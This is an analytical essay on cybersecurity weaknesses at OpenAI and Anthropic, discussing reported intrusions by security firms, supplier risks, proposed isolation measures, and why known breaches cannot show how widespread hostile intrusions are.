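
In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta reports that Rosen thinks closing the gap would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta adds that this could slow the companies' work on their models. At OpenAI, for example, such isolation would rule out a very convenient tool, a coding agent that can open a pull request in the company's main repository from an ordinary ChatGPT account.

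Rosen also wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. These would be most useful against attacks by states, whose methods a company may never see. They would have made little difference to the sign-on flaw, which OpenAI could have found by testing its own login service.

Suppliers are a harder problem because a company can't decide to secure someone else's software. An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September criticized the company for relying on conventional business software while it developed dangerous technology, according to 凤凰网. But replacing Slack or a payroll system with in-house software would introduce new flaws, and far fewer people would be checking the code. Keeping research discussions out of tools that outside apps can read would take less work, and would have reduced what Cathedral found.

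### What one successful chain can show

Hacktron showed that an intruder on OpenAI's forum could reach the company's code. Before July, OpenAI might have believed this was impossible, but a single break-in is enough to disprove that, however good the company's security is elsewhere.

The intrusion shows much less about how common such weaknesses are. Hacktron had been looking at leading AI companies for months, and hasn't published a list of the ones it tried and failed to get into. The headline would be the same if the first route it tried had worked or if it had tried ten routes at five companies and only one had worked, but the state of security across the industry would be very different. Cathedral's failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are known only because Anthropic mentioned them.

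Publicly known intrusions overrepresent friendly intruders, who stop early and report what they find. Security firms publish their successes because publicity brings them customers. Criminals and spies keep quiet, and the 2023 breach shows that a company may do the same. The number of known cases therefore can't show how often hostile intruders have succeeded.

These cases also cannot show whether AI companies are worse protected than others. A fairer test would have teams with similar skill, time and budgets attack AI companies, banks and cloud providers and report every result, including failures. OpenAI already pays for simulated attacks, so it could at least publish how often they succeed and how long its staff take to notice them.

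OpenAI could also say whether anyone else used the sign-on flaw before Hacktron did. After Cathedral's intrusion, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of other attackers using the same weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't seem to have made a similar statement, although its login records might well show whether anyone else used the flaw.
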